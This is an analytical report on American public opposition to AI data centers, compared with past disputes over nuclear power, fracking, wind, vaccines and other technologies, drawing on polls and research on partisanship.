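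Opponents of data centers also have wealthy backers. Lyman cites an American Energy Institute count that found 12 groups fighting data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. In 2024, the foundation of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave $1,255,000 to the education arm of Americans for Financial Reform, which later signed the letter demanding a national moratorium. National organizations also publish guides for local campaigners, including one from the AI Now Institute on using state and local policy to stop data centers. Local opposition is therefore not always spontaneous, though residents who use a national group's guide may have their own reasons to object.

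Transformer also notes that Public First Action, which Stewart founded to promote AI safeguards, presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" even though its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a company then worth $380 billion.

| Who raised or spent the money | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | About $50 million | Cash available in August 2026 |
| Leading the Future | At least $50 million | Donations for work on AI policy and elections |
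| Twelve groups opposing data centers | More than $39 million | Foreign donations, not necessarily for work on data centers |
| Midterm election campaigns | More than $380 million | Television advertisements that mentioned data centers |

These amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show which side spent more overall. But critics of data centers probably had a large advantage on television, since nearly all the ads on the subject in the closest races were negative.

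Lyman wants Congress to make nonprofits disclose money from foreign sources. That would cover the Wyss grant, which the foundation already lists publicly, but any American donors to Build American AI could remain anonymous. Lyman also advises state and local officials to make sure the public knows who funds any advocacy group that tries to influence a data center decision. This broader disclosure would apply equally to supporters and opponents.

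## Nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s

Americans turned against nuclear power plants long before social media existed. As with data centers, large companies wanted to build unfamiliar installations near towns that expected to bear the risks, and supporters warned that the country would fall behind without them. The case suggests how far such a dispute can go when people follow it through newspapers, leaflets and three television networks.

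### A promise that crossed party lines

President Dwight Eisenhower promoted peaceful nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The next year Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". The commission was responsible for both promoting the industry and protecting the public from it. *‘We Are All Harrisburg’* (Del Pero, 2015) describes enthusiasm for nuclear power on both the left and the right. Even Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, hoped in 1962 that nuclear energy would let people break up "monster cities" into smaller communities.

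Utilities needed more persuading. In 1957 Congress capped utilities' liability for accidents, after insurers declined to cover the risk. In 1963 General Electric began selling plants at a fixed price and was prepared to lose money in the hope of creating a market, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Utilities committed to 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, three times as many as in the previous 11 years.

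Early opponents mostly objected to spoiled scenery and to the warm water that plants returned to rivers. By the 1970s they talked more about accidents and radioactive waste, and some experts had joined them. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear business to campaign against nuclear power.

In 1976, opponents of nuclear power put measures on the ballot in seven states. Most would have blocked new plants unless utilities accepted full liability for accidents and satisfied the legislature about safety and waste. California voted first, in June, and rejected its measure by about two to one. Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington rejected theirs in November.

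Voters judged nuclear power differently when a plant was proposed nearby. In 1978, 70% of voters in Kern County, a conservative farming area of California, rejected a nuclear plant that would have supplied Los Angeles. Del Pero describes an alliance of conservative agricultural businesses and progressive environmentalists against the city, big business and trade unions.

At Seabrook, New Hampshire, fishermen who feared that warm water from a planned nuclear plant would harm their catch sided with radical environmentalists. On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 people led by the Clamshell Alliance occupied the plant's construction site. Police arrested 1,414 of them and held many in armories for up to two weeks, which turned a local protest into national news. The state's Republican governor, Meldrim Thomson, called the protest a cover for terrorism, and construction of the plant continued.

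### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a utility that hides faults at a nuclear plant, opened on March 16, 1979. Twelve days later, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

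Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulating the industry, estimated that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than from a chest X-ray. But the plant's owner played down the accident, and officials contradicted one another. About 150,000 people left, although the state had advised only about 3,500 to do so.

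In September 1981, police arrested about 1,900 people blockading Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast near an earthquake fault. This was more than were arrested at the earlier Seabrook protest. The blockade achieved little by itself, but just after it ended, an engineer discovered that the utility had used the wrong drawings to design earthquake supports. Regulators suspended the plant's license until the utility fixed the problem. The mistake delayed the plant more than the protesters did, and both reactors were running by 1986.

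The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island never opened commercially. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each plant. Suffolk County, which had a Republican chief executive, concluded in 1983 that Long Island was too crowded to evacuate in time and refused to take part in planning. New York's Democratic governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county. In 1989 the state and the utility agreed to close the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion against an original estimate of under $100 million.

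In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Massachusetts Governor Michael Dukakis, a Democrat, then refused to join evacuation planning for the Seabrook plant, close to the state line. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in 1988 with one reactor finished but unlicensed. Regulators let the reactor start in 1990.

### The campaign against nuclear weapons

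Opponents of nuclear power plants wanted utilities to stop building reactors. A separate campaign, the nuclear weapons freeze, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980. Ten states voted on a freeze in the fall of 1982, and nine approved it.

Fear of nuclear weapons had made people readier to fear reactors. Boyer (1984) recalls in *From Activism to Apathy* that radioactive strontium from weapons tests began to show up in wheat and milk in 1959, years before most Americans had heard of a reactor accident. Breeder reactors also linked the two technologies, because they produce plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or go into weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Jimmy Carter made this link one of the main reasons for opposing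 a breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee.

By the early 1980s utilities had stopped ordering plants, and activists who had learned civil disobedience at Seabrook and Diablo Canyon used it in the disarmament campaign. Combining the two causes could lose allies, since a Kern County farmer could oppose a reactor without objecting to US military policy.

The proposed nuclear weapons freeze divided party leaders more clearly than reactors had. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, opposed it and claimed in 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate the freeze movement. An FBI report released in 1983 found that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Democrats endorsed a freeze in their 1984 platform.

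The timing doesn't always support the common view that films changed minds on both subjects. *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, drew a record audience in November 1983, but public expectations of such a war had already peaked in 1982, according to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis.

### What the polls recorded

Some of the country's ambivalence about nuclear power predated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although by 1985 most pundits dated it to the accident, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* observed. In a 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48% of Americans favored building more plants and 31% were opposed. In October 1978, the Harris poll found that 56% of people opposed a plant in their own community and 35% favored one, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. Resources for the Future's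 *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that opinion on local plants had hardly changed in another poll taken just after the accident.

The accident had more effect on opinion about building plants in general. In the Harris series, supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterward. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared for a time in the autumn, when a presidential commission published its report, and was 12 points in January 1980. A little over half of the initial drop therefore lasted at least nine months.

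Poll results depended heavily on wording, so campaigners on either side could cite a large majority. Between 67% and 75% of people approved of a temporary halt until officials had settled questions about safety, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards.

The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled the long-running polls in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa writes that a vast majority supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island, the public was ambivalent after it, and a vast majority was opposed after Chernobyl. "Vast majority" overstates support in the late 1970s, given the 48% in the 1976 poll, but the later opposition was large and lasting. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favor.

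### When the parties took sides

At first, nuclear power divided members of the same party, especially Democrats. Senator Henry Jackson and labor leaders wanted more reactors, while California's governor, Jerry Brown, sided with environmentalists. According to Del Pero, Carter feared the issue could break the party apart.

The parties' leaders began to disagree about nuclear power in 1976. Carter wanted to keep dependence on it to the minimum necessary, while President Gerald Ford had set a goal of at least 200 plants within a decade. By 1980 the disagreement was explicit in the party platforms. The Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternatives became available, and the Republican platform called for using more nuclear power sooner. Concerns about cost could still cross party lines. Reagan revived the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1981, but conservative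 analysts joined its critics as its estimated cost rose from $400 million to $8 billion, and Congress ended the project in 1983.

It is harder to tell when voters divided by party. Gallup's question about using nuclear energy for electricity, the longest series available by party, began in 1994, so it can't show the gap at the time of Three Mile Island. *Nuclear reactions*, a post-accident review of surveys, found that most demographic factors apart from gender had a modest influence on attitudes.

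Republican and Democratic support for nuclear energy has often moved in the same direction in Gallup's polls. Common Dreams (2016) reports that support fell from 68% to 53% among Republicans and from 42% to 34% among Democrats between 2015 and 2016. Gallup noted that gas prices were relatively low in 2016, and Americans tend to be less open to nuclear energy when oil is cheap. By 2025, overall support had risen back to 61%, with 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats in favor, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The partisan gap persisted through these shifts, at 26 points in 2015, 19 in 2016 and 28 in 2025.

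The parties are closer on whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favor. Although the party platforms clashed over nuclear power in 1980, this 10-point gap was the smallest for any of the six energy sources in the survey. The gap for wind was 59 points. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm with long ties to the nuclear industry, found that most Americans only "somewhat" favor or oppose nuclear energy.

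The share of Democrats who favored more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 percentage points between 2021 and 2026. Some may have followed party leaders such as President Joe Biden, who signed subsidies for struggling reactors in 2021. But leaders and voters may also have responded separately to climate change and rising demand for electricity.

### Seven ways to talk about a reactor

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how arguments about nuclear power changed from 1945 until after Chernobyl. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on moments when events put nuclear power in the news.

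In each they looked for what they called interpretive packages. A package consists of a central idea, or frame, and the metaphors, slogans, examples and images that bring it to mind. They found seven:

| Package | Central idea | Usual position on nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Society depends on new technology and economic growth | For |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil | For |
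| Soft paths | Conservation and small-scale renewable energy suit a better way of life | Against |
| Public accountability | Companies put profit first, and the public can't control them | Against |
| Not cost-effective | Reactors are a bad buy compared with the alternatives | Against |
| Runaway | People have released a force they don't understand and can't call back | Against, often with resignation |
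| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price may follow | Undecided |

People can use the same package and still disagree. *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power* (Mulder, 2012), which applies the idea to the Netherlands, gives the example of economic growth. One person can argue that reactors help growth, another that they endanger it, and a third that society doesn't need growth at all. Mulder also warns that if a nuclear company sends people safety information they can't understand, it will make them think about safety without calming them.

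Gamson and Modigliani found that until the late 1960s, nuclear power was almost always interpreted as a story of progress. When some of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966, the national media paid very little attention. Journalists had no established story about dangerous reactors to fit the accident into, but by 1979 they had several. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of interpreting the accident at Three Mile Island. *Time* put the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

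Gamson and Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, because people also draw on experience and conversation, and journalists pick up ideas from the public. They did not claim that the media caused opinion to change, but they argued that changes in coverage help to explain why support fell before Three Mile Island, why it recovered when publicity died down, why people accepted reactors in general but refused them locally, and why the relationship between age and support changed. For instance, someone who sees nuclear power as a devil's bargain can approve of it when a pollster mentions the nation's energy supply and reject it when the pollster mentions their town.

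The approach makes sense of polls that look contradictory, but it can't establish how much the coverage mattered. Events such as accidents and oil shortages changed both news and opinion, and nobody could observe how the same public would have responded to different coverage. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that builds on the same method, adds that opponents' rhetoric went beyond what the media reported, so a study of national news would miss some of what people heard at a meeting in Kern County.

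### Did journalists misrepresent the experts?

The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter blamed the media much more directly. In their 1980s surveys, including *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), around nine in ten scientists thought nuclear development should go ahead, while leading journalists were far more doubtful. Rothman and Lichter argued that reporters relied so heavily on a few critics that the public wrongly believed the experts were divided. They suspected that many opponents of nuclear power were really objecting to American capitalism.

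Charles Helm challenged this last point in an exchange with them, *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988). A link between left-wing views and doubts about reactors doesn't show that the views caused the doubts. The scientists' judgment also covered only part of the dispute. A physicist may know whether a reactor design is safe but have no special knowledge of whether a utility can build it on budget or will tell the truth after an accident.

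Coverage of Three Mile Island was less alarming than its critics suggested. The presidential commission on the accident found more reassuring statements than alarming ones in the news reports it analyzed. In a national poll described by Resources for the Future, one person in four said the press had greatly exaggerated the danger, while consistent majorities said the plant's owner had concealed it.

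Trust may have mattered more than information. In *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, Levi and Holder (1988) surveyed 289 undergraduates at a school near a nuclear plant. Supporters knew as many facts about nuclear power as opponents did, but had more trust in what officials and companies told them. Students at one school do not represent the American public, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opponents were simply misinformed.

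### How a small release of radiation became a national event

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. News of a hazard passes through scientists, the media, cultural groups, and networks of friends and family, which the paper calls amplification stations. People at each station can stress some parts of the message and drop others. Those who receive it may then protest, move away or vote differently, and their actions affect others who had no contact with the hazard.

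The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation, but confused and dramatic reports led tens of thousands of families to leave. Regulators responded with emergency planning rules for nuclear plants across the country. Suffolk County used those rules to oppose the Shoreham plant, and Long Island's electricity customers had to pay for it although it never supplied them with power.

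People's sense of risk can grow without a platform ranking the news. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which it grew as people passed a message about a controversial subject along a chain.

People had sound reasons to worry more about another accident after Three Mile Island, though the word "amplification" can suggest that experts know the true size of a risk and everyone else distorts it. The one-millirem dose did not reflect how much worse the accident could have been, and people had learned that operators lacked training for such an emergency and that the owner would play it down. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) notes that people can play risks down as well as up. The theory can therefore describe both the silence about the Fermi reactor and the alarm in 1979, but it is little help in predicting which reaction an accident will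 cause.

### Did protest and fear stop nuclear power?

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States* (Nivola, 2004) describes a widespread belief that an unusually fearful public and hostile regulators, rather than economics, held the nuclear industry back. Psychologist Steven Pinker has blamed "unfounded fears" (quoted in *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, The New Atlantis).

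Utilities' retreat from nuclear power began before the Three Mile Island accident, and most of the early cutbacks also came before the Seabrook occupation, so those events alone don't explain it. According to Del Pero, by 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of the 191 plants they were building and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 more between 1975 and 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

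One reason utilities put off reactors was that they needed less power than they had expected. Americans' electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to around 3% after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility that expected 7% growth would plan to almost double its supply in ten years, but at 3% it would need only about a third more.

Borrowing also became much more expensive. Suppose a utility borrows $100 million at the end of each year for ten years to build a plant. At 5% interest, it owes about $1.26 billion when the plant is finished. At 12%, which was not unusual around 1980, it owes about $1.75 billion. If the plant then waits three years for a license, interest adds about $200 million at the lower rate and $710 million at the higher one.

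The effects of protest and economics are hard to separate. Opponents learned to delay plants through hearings and lawsuits, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. New safety rules forced companies to redesign half-built plants. Opposition therefore caused some of the rise in costs, but companies also caused some of it by promising too much and managing their projects badly.

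Analysts still disagree about why nuclear power declined. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* blames government policy and denies that nuclear power has any inherent economic flaw. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power, Energy Markets and Proliferation* argues that market economics did more than anything else to halt nuclear programs worldwide. In the United States, weak demand and high costs explain the collapse in orders better than opposition does, because the collapse came first. Opposition explains why Shoreham closed after its owner had paid for it, and it probably made a recovery harder after 1979. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes public acceptance as necessary but not sufficient for new reactors.

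### Reactors and data centers compared

In March 2026, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% of Americans would oppose a local data center, compared with 53% who would oppose a local nuclear plant. Opposition to a nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The pollster used nearly identical wording for both questions, and the tables in Gallup (2026) allow a comparison by group:

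| Group | Oppose a local nuclear plant | Oppose a local AI data center | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 71% | 18 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 63% | 20 points |
| Independents | 54% | 74% | 20 points |
| Democrats | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| Men | 38% | 68% | 30 points |
| Women | 67% | 76% | 9 points |

Republicans, independents and Democrats all prefer a reactor to a data center by about the same margin, so party loyalty can't explain why data centers are less popular. The partisan gap is also similar, at 14 points for a nuclear plant and 12 for a data center. The gap between men and women is much larger for nuclear power than for data centers. Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people, so the margin of error for each group is wide. Hardly any respondents had a reactor proposal to worry about, while many had read about data centers planned nearby.

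People accept both reactors and data centers more readily when they are built somewhere else. But federal regulators control nuclear safety, so opponents of reactors often had to fight through federal hearings, while opponents of a data center can usually start with the county board. Delay also hurts the builders differently, because a utility couldn't move a half-built reactor, whereas a technology company that is refused permission to build can try another county.

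Both disputes involve distrust of those in charge. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the industry it regulated, and residents now distrust county officials who want the tax revenue from a data center. Koyama and colleagues grouped opposing Reddit posts, and about a third of those posts complained of secretive or unfair approvals. With few changes, the public accountability package could become a story about tech oligarchs.

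Supporters of reactors also warned of foreign rivals. In the 1970s Representative John Wydler, a New York Republican, accused Carter of accepting an "Atomic Sputnik", meaning that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in nuclear energy as it had in space. A campaigner for Maine's only nuclear plant warned that Japan threatened the United States with "economic annihilation". Opponents of reactors could answer that plutonium from power programs might end up in bombs, a more concrete security argument than residents fighting a data center usually have.

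Data centers have had no accident like Three Mile Island. Their burdens, such as noise, water use and higher electricity bills, are mostly gradual, so public opinion is less likely to change suddenly. They may also be harder to forget. Support for reactors partly recovered once the accident left the headlines, but households get an electricity bill every month. Electricity prices rose 6.1% in the year to April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), and people may blame data centers for the increase whether or not the centers caused it.

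Opposition to data centers spread much faster than opposition to nuclear power. Residents of Bodega Bay, California, were fighting a reactor by the early 1960s, but Harris did not find a strong majority against local plants until 1978. Gallup found 71% opposed to local data centers less than two years after the scattered fights of 2024. Social media may have contributed, and the pace of construction did too. By June 2026, opponents were fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, far more than all the reactors utilities ever ordered. As a result, many more communities faced a proposal at the same time.

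In both cases, people who disagreed about national politics opposed the same local project. Kern County's farmers and environmentalists did so in 1978, before the party platforms had diverged on nuclear power. Such alliances continued after national leaders split over the issue in 1980. In 1983, a county with a Republican chief executive was fighting the Shoreham plant alongside a Democratic governor, while a Republican president promoted nuclear power.

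## Other technologies and other countries: when disputes became partisan and when they did not

Alliances between left and right against nuclear plants survived after party leaders split over the issue. In other disputes, such alliances broke up or were never tested in this way because party leaders stayed out. Fracking is the most useful comparison with data centers because one researcher measured when party began to matter in local decisions.

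### Fracking in New York

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, releases gas or oil from rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. As with data centers, the first objections in New York came from residents across the political spectrum who worried about water, noise and heavy industry in the countryside. In an April 2013 poll cited by Common Dreams (2013), opposition was highest upstate, at 50%, although the region tends to be conservative and stood to gain most from the gas.

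New York's Democratic governor banned fracking in 2014. Teirstein and Yoder report that fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials portrayed the movement against fracking as an environmentalist ploy that would hurt working-class communities. Kamala Harris promised a national ban in 2019, and Trump attacked her for it in 2024. But voters were already divided by party in 2015, when Gallup found that 66% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats favored fracking, a gap of 40 points. The gap shrank to 30 points a year later, when Republican support fell to 55%.

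Online argument seems to have helped opponents of fracking organize. *No Fracking Way!* (Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues, 2015) found that the documentary *Gasland* increased discussion of fracking on social media and in the press, and that local screenings contributed to protests. This is evidence that fracking became politicized, but not that the parties moved further apart on it.

*Fuel for Debate* (Dokshin, 2017) tracked which New York towns and cities used zoning to ban fracking between March 2010 and July 2013, to see whether local harms or party mattered more. Overall, 16.5% passed bans, but only three of the 65 communities within ten miles of a proposed well did. Bans were most likely about 40 miles from a proposed well. Dokshin attributes this to landowners near the wells expecting to profit and fighting the bans, while people farther out feared pollution and had little prospect of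 payment. A ban was less than half as likely where landowners had formed a coalition to negotiate with gas companies.

Party mattered little at first and a great deal later. Take two towns that are alike except that the Democratic vote is about 12 percentage points higher in one of them. Dokshin's model gives the more Democratic town's chance of passing a ban, relative to the other's, as

exp(−0.196 + 0.0271 × months since March 2010)

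where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. In March 2010 the result is 0.82, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the two towns were about equally likely to act. By July 2013, 40 months later, it is 2.43, which makes the more Democratic town 143% more likely to pass a ban.

The places that passed bans also changed. In the second half of the period, bans in Democratic-leaning communities were more scattered, and some were in towns with no shale beneath them, where the local harms of drilling can hardly explain a ban. The four bans closest to proposed wells and the seven farthest away all came from communities with Democratic majorities.

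Party loyalty is one remaining explanation, but Democrats are also more worried about climate change, so they could have come to oppose gas on principle as they learned more about it. The model measures the passage of time, not what politicians said, and it can't show whether Democratic towns became more supportive of bans or Republican towns less supportive. Dokshin did find a similar pattern among individuals in one rural town, where residents' financial interests influenced whether they spoke out on a proposed ban, but their politics mattered far more.

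In Illinois, Dokshin and Buday found that large advocacy organizations recruited Democrats to oppose fracking regardless of how far away they lived. So a local dispute can become partisan through mailing lists and volunteers as well as social media.

### Wind power

Early fights over wind turbines were about views, noise and birds, and they divided both parties. Massachusetts's Democratic senator Ted Kennedy and Republican governor Mitt Romney both opposed Cape Wind, an offshore project, while Republican governors in Texas presided over a boom in wind power. Trump later made opposing turbines a personal cause. Claims that offshore turbines were killing whales spread on Facebook in 2023. Trump halted new offshore leasing on his first day back in office in January 2025.

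National opinion on wind power has divided by party. In Pew Research Center surveys, Republican support for more wind farms fell from 75% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, while Democratic support stayed close to 90%, so the gap grew from roughly 15 points to about 30. Gallup found a 59-point gap in 2026 when it asked whether the country should put more emphasis on wind.

Local opposition to wind projects, by contrast, showed no clear link to how an area voted, at least before Trump took office. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, searched almost 36,000 news articles for protests, lawsuits, legislation and critical letters aimed at wind projects from 2000 to 2016. They found opposition to 197 of 1,184 projects in the United States, or 17%. The Republican share of the vote averaged 68% around the projects that met opposition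 and 67% around those that did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Size mattered more than party in opposition to wind projects. The projects that faced opposition averaged 60 turbines, compared with 39 for the rest. Projects with some community ownership, which usually shares profits locally, met less resistance. Race and ethnicity were the strongest predictors of opposition, which was more common in whiter areas. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that experts disagree about what that means.

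These are averages for places, so they don't show which residents objected. They also don't rule out that party mattered more after 2016. But they do show that people can fight over nearby turbines without dividing the way they do on national energy policy.

Party did matter in Canada, where places that opposed wind projects gave the Liberal Party 35% of the vote on average, compared with 42% elsewhere. Ontario's Liberal government had promoted wind power and taken away local communities' ability to block it. In an earlier study, *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016), Stokes estimated that the Liberals lost 4 to 10 percentage points in precincts near turbines. Voters there could connect the turbines with a party without seeing hostile social media posts, because the Liberal government had imposed the projects.

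### Climate policy and Covid-19 vaccines

Energy companies and other industries objected early to the cost of limiting greenhouse gases, but the parties had not yet taken opposite sides. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect. The division became clearer after the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions. Democratic Vice President Al Gore championed the treaty, and Republican President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright report that about half of each party thought in 1997 that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans thought so. Facebook opened to the general public only in late 2006, so engagement ranking can explain little of that change. The cues from politicians that Merkley and Stecula counted in news coverage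 are a more likely explanation.

Opinion on Covid-19 vaccines divided much faster. Early doubts were about safety and how quickly the vaccines were being developed, and they changed with the political news. In July 2020, Gallup found Democrats 34 points more willing than Republicans to be vaccinated. That gap had nearly vanished by late September, when Trump was promising a vaccine soon and Harris had said she would not take his word that it was safe. A year later, KFF, a health research organization, found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose, a gap of 32 points.

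Republican leaders' cues were more mixed than that gap suggests. Trump had funded the vaccines and kept recommending them, and some of his supporters booed him for it at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis and Greg Abbott concentrated on fighting vaccine mandates. A leader who favors something can therefore lose followers to other leaders who attack the government for requiring it, which is roughly Trump's difficulty with data centers.

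Online content probably made some difference. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated that unflagged Facebook posts that raised doubts about vaccines reduced willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. Far more people saw the unflagged posts, many of which were accurate stories with an alarming emphasis. The estimate covers vaccination as a whole, but not the gap between the parties.

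### Genetically modified food and 5G masts

Critics were calling genetically modified crops "Frankenfood" by the early 1990s, and worries about health, the environment and corporate control of seeds have persisted. Online hostility was intense, and a 2013 Facebook page called March Against Monsanto, after the company that sold many of the seeds, led to protests in hundreds of cities. But presidents of both parties supported the crops, and members of Congress from both parties backed a national labeling law in 2016. Dan Kahan reported in 2015 that Americans' views of the risk did not divide by political outlook. In a Pew survey the next year, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said genetically modified foods were worse for people's health than other foods.

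Fears about radiation from phone masts also go back to the 1990s. In the spring of 2020, half of online adults in Britain came across a rumor that 5G mobile networks caused or spread Covid-19, according to the communications regulator Ofcom. Arsonists attacked dozens of masts. Michael Gove, a senior minister, called the theory dangerous nonsense, and no major party took it up. In the United States, Trump had presented 5G as a race the country had to win, but Democrats didn't respond by opposing it. No pollster seems to have measured opposition to the masts by party more than once, so the conclusion that no partisan gap opened is inferred from the lack of a dispute between the parties.

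### Which conditions go with a partisan gap?

The ratings below are rough judgments. Those for the volume of hostile content are the least certain, because nobody has measured it the same way across these disputes.

| Dispute | Clear and opposed party cues | Fit with existing party ideology | Organized interests tied to one party | Visible local costs | Volume of hostile online content | Resulting partisan gap |
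|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Yes, from the late 1990s | Strong | Yes | Low | High, but mostly after the gap opened | Wide |
| Wind power | Yes, especially under Trump | Strong | Partly | High | Moderate | Wide nationally, absent in local opposition before 2017 |
| Covid-19 vaccines | On mandates more than on vaccines | Strong on mandates | No | Low | Very high | Wide |
| Fracking | Yes | Strong | Yes | High | Moderate | Wide |
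| Genetically modified food | No | Weak | No | Low | High | About zero |
| 5G masts | No | Weak | No | Low | Very high for a few months | None evident |
| AI data centers, December 2026 | Partly | Partial | No | High | High | 12 to 15 points on local centers, 23 to 29 on building nationally |

Party cues and ideology best match which disputes became partisan. A wide gap followed wherever party leaders took opposite sides on at least part of the issue and the dispute fitted an older argument about regulation or energy. Hostile online content doesn't match the pattern, since genetically modified food and 5G attracted plenty of anger without dividing the parties, and opinion on climate change divided before most people had a social media feed. Local burdens don't match it either, since the gap is wide both for fracking, where they are high, and for climate policy, where they are low.

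Six completed cases are weak evidence. Four ended with a wide gap and two did not. Four yeses and two noes can be arranged in a column in 15 ways, so a random arrangement would match the outcomes perfectly one time in 15. With five unrelated columns of this kind, the chance that at least one would match is about 29%.

Another problem is that the columns are related. Leaders tend to take opposite sides on issues that already fit their ideologies and please their donors, so the cases can't show which of these conditions makes a dispute partisan. Hindsight also affects the ratings. Genetically modified food now seems a poor fit for either party, but a left-wing campaign against corporate control of farming would have been easy to imagine in 1995.

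Data centers fall between the two groups. Trump is firmly in favor of them, and most advertisements against them have come from Democrats, but governors of both parties have moved toward restricting them. The issue only partly fits party ideology, because Republicans who like industrial growth may also dislike tax breaks and outside interference with farmland. Organized interests also cross party lines. Building-trades unions, many of them traditional Democratic allies, support the projects, while AI companies give money to candidates in both parties. Polls show a moderate partisan gap, as one would expect under these conditions.

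### Data center politics outside the United States

Residents have also resisted data centers in the Netherlands, Ireland, Chile, Luxembourg and Spain, according to VU Amsterdam's *Our Cloud*. The Dutch dispute is older than the American one. DutchNews' *Data centres take over Noord Holland countryside, and energy supplies* (2020) describes farmers complaining that data centers were driving up land prices. In Datacenter Forum's *microsoft ignoring local legislation amidst growing opposition to new data centers*, Sandra Beckerman, a member of parliament, recalled that colleagues had laughed at her for raising the subject only months before parliament voted to investigate the centers' power use.

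Julia Rone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied opposition to data centers in the province of North Holland. Residents worried about electricity and water, but Rone (2023) found in *Reclaiming the power to decide over digital infrastructural projects* that their biggest complaint was the lack of a democratic process. They felt that officials had made deals with multinational companies behind their backs. The terms included tax breaks, cheap farmland and subsidized energy, according to Rone's *Pushback against energy-guzzling data centres grows*. Most residents wanted a say in where and how companies built the centers and did not object to data centers as such.

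The dispute then spread through the national media and the courts to the Dutch Senate, which demanded a national strategy. The opposition did not split along party lines as the dispute gained national attention. Rone writes that the dispute united people across ideological divides, and that the Green-Left and farmers both found reasons to object. The Dutch debate online may not have split by party either. Data School's *Between Metaphors of the Cloud and Critical Questioning* mapped who retweeted whom and found the technology industry in a cluster far from everyone else.

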